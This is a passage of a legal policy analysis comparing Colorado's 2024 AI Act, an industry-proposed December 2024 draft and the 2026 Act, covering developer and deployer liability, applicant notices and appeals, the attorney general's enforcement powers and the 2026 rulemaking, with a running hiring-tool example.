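Weiser's plan would have helped CTA's members that buy AI tools and burdened those that sell them. One assessment by a vendor with 500 customers is cheaper than 500 assessments by the customers. But the vendor cannot see everything that affects the outcome. For example, whether a hiring tool excludes older applicants at a particular company depends partly on who applies there and on whether the recruiter reads only the ten highest-ranked applications. It would probably have been best for the vendor to test the tool before sale and for the employer to check its own results, which the 2024 Act had attempted in a cumbersome way.

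### The August 2025 dispute over liability

The December 2024 draft did not address how a developer and a deployer should share liability when both contributed to discrimination. That question became the main obstacle in the August 2025 special session. The Colorado General Assembly (2025) summarized Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill, Senate Bill 25B-004, as making the two "jointly and severally liable" for any violation of law resulting from the deployer's use of the developer's system.

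Joint and several liability means that an injured person can collect the full award from either business. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. The applicant can collect all $100,000 from the employer, which must then try to recover $70,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the employer loses that $70,000. If each business owed only its own share, the applicant would lose it instead, collecting only $30,000 from the employer.

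The original bill protected a developer that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and had neither intended nor been able to foresee it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. That protection was still in the bill on August 21, when Rodriguez questioned Adams Price, then chair of CTA's board, at a committee hearing. (The article once gives his surname as "Adams", but the Colorado Technology Association lists him as Adams Price.)

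Rodriguez asked whether a developer should be liable if a customer used its system as intended, without modifying it, and the system caused harm. "Someone should have liability," Price replied. "I don't think both should have liability." He explained that a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot directly see how the system affects that person.

This was a weak answer. In Rodriguez's example the customer had done nothing unusual, so the developer was probably the business best able to prevent the harm. Price did not say who the "someone" should be. But he objected specifically to *joint and several* liability, which left room for a developer to pay for its own share of the fault. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation came closer to proposing that at the same hearing, when she said that developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled.

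Three days later, Rodriguez introduced an amendment that removed the developer's protections. The Sum & Substance reported that a developer would have been jointly and severally liable if any one of these conditions applied:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- The deployer used it in a way that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
- Data that the deployer provided using its own independent judgment had not materially altered the output.

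The last condition was so broad that a developer could have been liable for a use it had never anticipated, simply because the customer's data had not changed the output. A court would have set each business's percentage share, and one that paid more could have claimed the difference from the other.

CTA, TechNet and the Chamber responded with the example of hiring, arguing that developers do not make employment decisions and cannot see enough of a customer's data to know whether a decision breaks the law. The groups also warned that employers might hand their decisions about discrimination to software vendors. Rodriguez had the opposite worry, that people would sue the employer for bias that came from the vendor's system, which the employer might not fully understand.

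The employer could reasonably expect the vendor to pay if the hiring tool's ranking was biased when the vendor sold it, and the vendor could reasonably expect the employer to pay if the employer had retrained the tool on biased records. Dividing liability by percentage of fault can deal with both cases, but under joint liability a large vendor would still have risked paying for a small employer's mistakes. The chief data officer of the governor's technology office told the committee that the original bill could also create "substantial legal liability" for the state if its vendors misused AI.

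Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to continue negotiating, but the deal collapsed and legislators passed only a delay. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* quoted Representative Brianna Titone, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make". Her claim was too sweeping, given Beck's testimony, but Price's answer helps to explain her suspicion. Simon concluded in *Colorado's AI Act* that the industry had won only a few months' delay and no protection from liability, though the 2026 Act soon gave it considerably more.

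### Fault under the 2026 Act

The 2026 Act removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the yearly reviews. This went far beyond the December 2024 draft, which would have kept the duty of care and a reduced set of assessments. In *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws, Rice points out that businesses also lost the rebuttable presumption and the defense for following a risk framework. As under the 2024 Act, complying with the law is no defense to a discrimination claim under another law.

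Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, its known limitations and risks, and the categories of its training data, as far as they know them. The groups thus got the "known" risks standard they preferred. Developers no longer have to describe how they tested for discrimination, so a vendor that has never tested its hiring tool may have little to disclose. A foreseeability standard remains only for updates, where developers must give notice of any that they know, or reasonably should know, are likely to materially affect a system's relevant outputs.

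A substantial modification now means a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Risk is no longer part of the definition. If the employer retrains the hiring tool on biased records but still uses it to rank applicants, the employer probably hasn't substantially modified it, even if the rankings become much worse.

When a covered system materially influences a decision that violates state anti-discrimination law, a court must now divide liability between the developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This list resembles the "intended and contracted uses" in the 2024 Act and the draft, but it is longer, which makes it harder for a developer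 to rely on its contract. For example, a developer that advertises automatic screening cannot avoid liability by stating in the contract that the tool is only advisory.

The Act does not create joint and several liability, except where existing law permits it. It also voids contract terms that make one business cover the other's liability for discriminatory acts, though both can still buy insurance. This prevents a large vendor or employer from using its bargaining power to make a small employer or start-up pay for the larger company's bias. The Act makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for.

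How much this adds to vendors' liability is still unclear. The Act provides that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case, but also that the Act creates no new private right of action. A court may have to decide whether an applicant can sue a vendor that existing anti-discrimination law would not otherwise cover.

In the hiring example, the vendor could bear part of the fault for a biased ranking because it sold the tool to rank applicants and the employer used it for that purpose. The employer could bear part for ignoring everyone below tenth place. Dividing the fault will require evidence of what each business did. Both must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years, but the Act does not require either to check whether the tool ranks one group of applicants below another.

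## Notices, appeals and the attorney general's powers

Suppose the hiring tool misreads an applicant's résumé, records that she lacks a license she holds, and ranks her fortieth. The recruiter reads only the top ten applications, so nobody notices the mistake. She could have appealed and asked the employer to correct the error under the 2024 Act, while the December 2024 draft would have let her report her concerns to the attorney general instead.

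### What the rejected applicant would have received

| | 2024 Act | December 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the employer uses a high-risk AI system, with its purpose and a plain-language description | No proposed change |
| Explanation | The principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed | A statement that an AI system was a substantial factor, and which system it was |
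| Data | The types of data the system used and their sources | Nothing |
| Errors | A chance to correct wrong personal data | Nothing |
| Challenge | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | A statement that she could report concerns to the attorney general |

Some of the second column is inference. The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce described the change only as affecting the "consumer right to appeal". But their text puts new items ahead of the old ones and leaves two items numbered (II), which makes sense only if they meant to strike the old list, including the reasons and the right to correct data. The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, gives consumers a right to correct their data, but it doesn't cover job applicants, so she could not have relied on it instead.

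The groups argued that the attorney general could use the reports to spot trends among companies, industries and systems and decide what to investigate. That would have been useful, because one rejected applicant cannot see a pattern. If 60 older applicants to a dozen employers all reported the same tool, the attorney general would have good grounds to investigate the vendor, whereas separate appeals to those employers might never have revealed the problem. Naming the system, which the 2024 Act did not expressly require, would have made the reports easier to match.

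Still, a report to the attorney general would have been a poor substitute for an appeal. The attorney general would have had to review consumers' concerns but not answer them, and the draft would not have required the employer to reconsider the application. In this example, there may also be nothing to investigate, since misreading a license is not necessarily discrimination.

The proposal would also have weakened the reports it depended on. An applicant who doesn't know why the employer rejected her, or what data the tool used, has little to report to the attorney general. The groups didn't explain why they wanted the reporting channel to replace the appeal rather than add to it. Cost is a likely reason, since a job with 5,000 applicants could produce thousands of appeals.

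In its *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* presentation, the public interest coalition went further than the 2024 Act and asked for explanations that tell applicants what they could have done to get a different decision, as Minnesota's privacy law requires for some automated decisions. The coalition said a company that couldn't explain a decision this way shouldn't be allowed to use the system. This requirement would be hard to meet with a ranking tool, because an applicant's position depends partly on who else applied.

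The coalition also wanted the pre-decision notice to list the traits a system measures and explain how it measures them and why they matter. It considered this especially important for people with disabilities. An applicant with a speech impairment, for example, would want advance notice that software was going to score a recorded interview, so they could ask for an alternative.

The coalition's one complaint about the appeal itself was that the 2024 Act let a company refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's "best interest". It asked why the company should decide that. The Act gave the example of a delay that might endanger someone's life or safety, which would rarely arise in hiring.

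### Reporting discrimination to the attorney general

CTA and its partners wanted to remove the deployer's duty to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. Developers had the same 90 days to warn the attorney general and their known customers, and it is less clear how the groups wanted to change this duty. They labeled the change "Replace proactive disclosure", which suggests complete removal, but they also added conditions that would be pointless if the duty were deleted. Developers would have had to disclose only "previously undisclosed" risks, and a customer's report would apparently have counted only after the developer had investigated and confirmed it. Most likely, developers would still have had to warn their customers but not the attorney general.

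The groups made their legal argument in one sentence, writing that requiring a company to report itself for discrimination might be "legally problematic" in some circumstances. They did not name a law that the requirement would break. The constitutional right against self-incrimination, the most obvious possibility, doesn't protect corporations. The 2024 Act also excused businesses from any duty that would violate an evidentiary privilege, such as attorney-client privilege.

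They could have made a better argument from the Act's text. The Colorado General Assembly exempted from the state's open records law the documents that the attorney general requested, but not self-reports. A rejected applicant's lawyer might have tried to obtain an employer's report and use it in a discrimination lawsuit. That risk could have discouraged companies from looking for discrimination. Extending the exemption to self-reports would have reduced the risk without ending the duty to report.

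The coalition did not respond specifically on self-reporting in its presentation. But because companies can easily hide their use of automated systems, it wanted "ironclad disclosure obligations" with strong enforcement.

Under the 2024 Act, the attorney general could also request documents, including a developer's documentation and a deployer's impact assessments, without first suspecting a violation. The December 2024 draft would have required reasonable cause to believe the business had violated the Act. A business would have kept its 90 days to respond and could have gained another 45 by showing good cause. The groups said the reasonable-cause requirement matched other compliance regimes, in which businesses keep records and hand them over once an agency has grounds to investigate. They also said it fit the attorney general's powers under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's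 general law against deceptive business practices.

Requiring reasonable cause sensibly protects companies from speculative investigations, but it works badly for duties that nobody outside the company can observe. A job applicant can hardly tell whether an employer writes impact assessments every year or has never written one. Without self-reports, the attorney general would have had to rely largely on complaints from people who had not been told why they were turned down.

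### Trade secrets and other confidential information

The 2024 Act let businesses withhold trade secrets from most of the disclosures it required. CTA and its partners wanted this exemption to cover "other confidential or proprietary information" too. They said that some sensitive information falls outside Colorado's definition of a trade secret, and that a Connecticut bill, SB 2, included a similar protection.

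This could have covered a great deal, including a vendor's test results showing that its tool ranks older applicants lower. Those results might not be a trade secret, but the vendor would almost certainly consider them confidential. One of the proposed clauses also applied to the whole law, so a company could have argued that it didn't have to give such results even to the attorney general. The groups may not have intended this, because they kept a procedure for marking trade secrets in documents sent to the attorney general, which a company would hardly need if it could withhold that information.

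According to the coalition, legislators had already settled this point in a compromise. The original bill let companies withhold trade secrets and anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". Public interest groups rejected this, arguing that companies routinely call ordinary business information a trade secret and that "confidential" was even vaguer. The two sides agreed to exempt only trade secrets and to make companies tell consumers when they withheld something on that basis.

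This is one side's account of the negotiation, but the enacted bill is consistent with it. The December 2024 draft would have reversed the first part of the compromise and kept the second. It would also have required developers, as well as deployers, to give notice when they withheld information. The coalition warned that if anyone reopened the issue, it would push to remove the entire trade-secret exemption.

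### The right to cure and private lawsuits

The proposed right to cure would have required the attorney general to send a notice describing the violation and how to fix it, then wait 90 days before suing. CTA and its partners said this would restore a provision from earlier versions of the bill. They wanted the new law to encourage compliance instead of punishing businesses that acted in good faith but missed a technical requirement.

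But the right would have had no exception for deliberate or repeated violations, so an employer could have ignored the law until its first notice arrived and still had 90 days to comply. If the attorney general needed documents first, the employer could have taken up to 135 days to provide them, for a total of 225 days before a lawsuit.

Some violations are also difficult to cure. An employer can't undo a year of unlawful rejections as easily as it can start sending a missing notice. The attorney general, who had to specify the necessary steps in the notice of violation, could perhaps have told the employer to reconsider those applications, but by then other people would probably have the jobs.

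The coalition thought even the 2024 Act's defense for businesses that fixed their own violations was too generous. It wanted a right to cure only for accidental violations that involved fewer than 100 people and that a reasonably careful company would have missed. Excluding deliberate violations is sensible, but the limit of 100 people would make the right almost useless for hiring software, because a company with one faulty template could send thousands of applicants a defective notice in a week.

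The coalition also wanted to let consumers and local district attorneys sue. The 2024 Act made a violation an unfair trade practice but removed consumers' usual right to sue over it. CTA and its partners proposed to keep that restriction. The coalition argued that privacy laws across the country were "woefully underenforced" and that Colorado would repeat the mistake by relying on the attorney general alone.

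The budget for the 2026 Act supports this concern. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming that it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees. That is very little for a law covering employers, lenders, landlords and schools across the state. Allowing private lawsuits would add enforcement without adding state employees, but it could lead to expensive litigation over defective notices that harmed nobody.

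### Limits on the attorney general's rules

The 2024 Act let the attorney general write rules "as necessary" to implement and enforce it. The groups wanted the Act to bar rules that added to its requirements. They argued that open-ended authority to add requirements would violate Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far the legislature can hand its lawmaking power to the executive. In one note they wrote that such a delegation "could be" unconstitutional, but in another that it "would be".

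The argument seems weak against the 2024 Act, which tied the rules to implementation and enforcement and listed topics for them, such as the content of notices and impact assessments. An agency also generally can't use rules to override a statute. The new wording would mainly have given businesses another way to challenge detailed rules. For example, if the attorney general required employers to list the four factors that most affected a rejection, an employer could argue that this added to the duty to give "principal reasons", while the attorney general could reply that it only explained the phrase.

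The coalition supported the attorney general's authority to interpret and clarify the law, and listed it among the provisions it liked.

### The applicant's rights under the 2026 Act

The 2026 Act gives the applicant much more than the December 2024 draft would have, though less explanation than the 2024 Act. The employer must tell her that it uses a covered system, but a prominent public notice or link near the point where she applies is enough. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's notice must also describe what information affects the output and what role a human plays.

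Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain her rights. It must also tell her how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Act no longer expressly requires the employer to give the principal reasons for its decision, so it might tell her that software ranked the applications and a recruiter read the top ten, without mentioning the missing license. She would probably have to request her data to discover the mistake.

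She could then correct the record about the license, but not challenge the score as an error, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Corrections follow the Colorado Privacy Act's process, but some of that law's exceptions do not apply, including the one for job applicants. Rice notes that after the working group published its proposal, Senator Rodriguez added language preserving correction rights against businesses exempt from the privacy law.

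The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. The 2024 Act did not define human review, but it required employers to offer it whenever technically feasible. Employers now have to offer it only to the extent "commercially reasonable". It is nearly always technically feasible for a recruiter to read one more résumé, but reading 4,990 of them may not be commercially reasonable. Rice also points out that the law does not appear to set a deadline for responding to consumers' requests.

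### The attorney general's powers under the 2026 Act

CTA and its partners got more of what they wanted on notices and the attorney general's powers. The 2026 Act removed the duties to report discrimination and the attorney general's separate power to request documents without suspecting a violation. The attorney general enforces the Act through the Consumer Protection Act, which the groups had cited as their model for document requests. Legislators did not require a special channel for complaints about AI decisions, though the attorney general's website has a general complaint form.

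The groups did not get the broader protection for confidential information. The main exemption still covers only trade secrets and information that other laws protect. A deployer that withholds information must tell the consumer, but no longer has to give the basis for withholding it. A narrow provision on how health-care organizations decide who qualifies for financial assistance does include "other confidential" information.

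The right to cure lasts 60 days, rather than the 90 CTA sought. The attorney general must offer it only if a cure seems possible, and can skip it for knowing or repeated violations. The right expires on January 1, 2030, and applies only to actions begun before that date, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general must report on cure periods each January from 2028, but this duty expires at the same time as the right, so legislators will receive only two reports before then.

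The coalition wanted a private right to sue for violations of the Act and enforcement by district attorneys, but got neither. Applicants keep their rights under other laws.

The 2026 Act does not include the groups' proposed ban on rules that add requirements. The attorney general may adopt rules "to implement and clarify" the Act and, by January 1, 2027, must adopt rules on consumers' rights and on the notices after an adverse decision. The attorney general's department, the Colorado Department of Law (2026), considers the whole Act open to discretionary rules. This authority is broader than Rice found in the bill as introduced, which Rice thought limited the rules to the two mandatory subjects and the meaning of "materially influence".

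### The rulemaking of August to December 2026

Attorney General Phil Weiser's office collected informal comments until July 13 and filed its proposed rules on August 11. The rules included detailed standards for the notice after an adverse decision and for meaningful human review, according to Byte Back (2026). The office's schedule in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a September 23 deadline for a revised draft, but the interim draft is dated October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing on October 26.

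In a cover letter with the interim draft, the office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise was not binding and asked the office to put it in the rules. He also wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, which would give more businesses a chance to cure. The current wording needs clarifying because, if a software bug stops an employer from sending 400 notices, it's not obvious whether the employer has made one mistake or violated the law repeatedly. Crenshaw also argued that parts of the interim draft went beyond the statute, much as CTA and its partners had feared in 2024.

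Technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes at the hearing, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, both members of the 2024 coalition, joined the children's advocacy group Fairplay in filing comments that asked for stronger rules. Kara Williams testified for EPIC.

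It is unclear whether the Colorado Technology Association filed comments or testified. *Comments on Rulemaking for The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), dated July 13, comes from the Consumer Technology Association, a separate national group. It is also unconfirmed whether the attorney general had adopted final rules by early December. The Act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, so an employer that rejects an applicant that month will have 30 days to send her the new notice.
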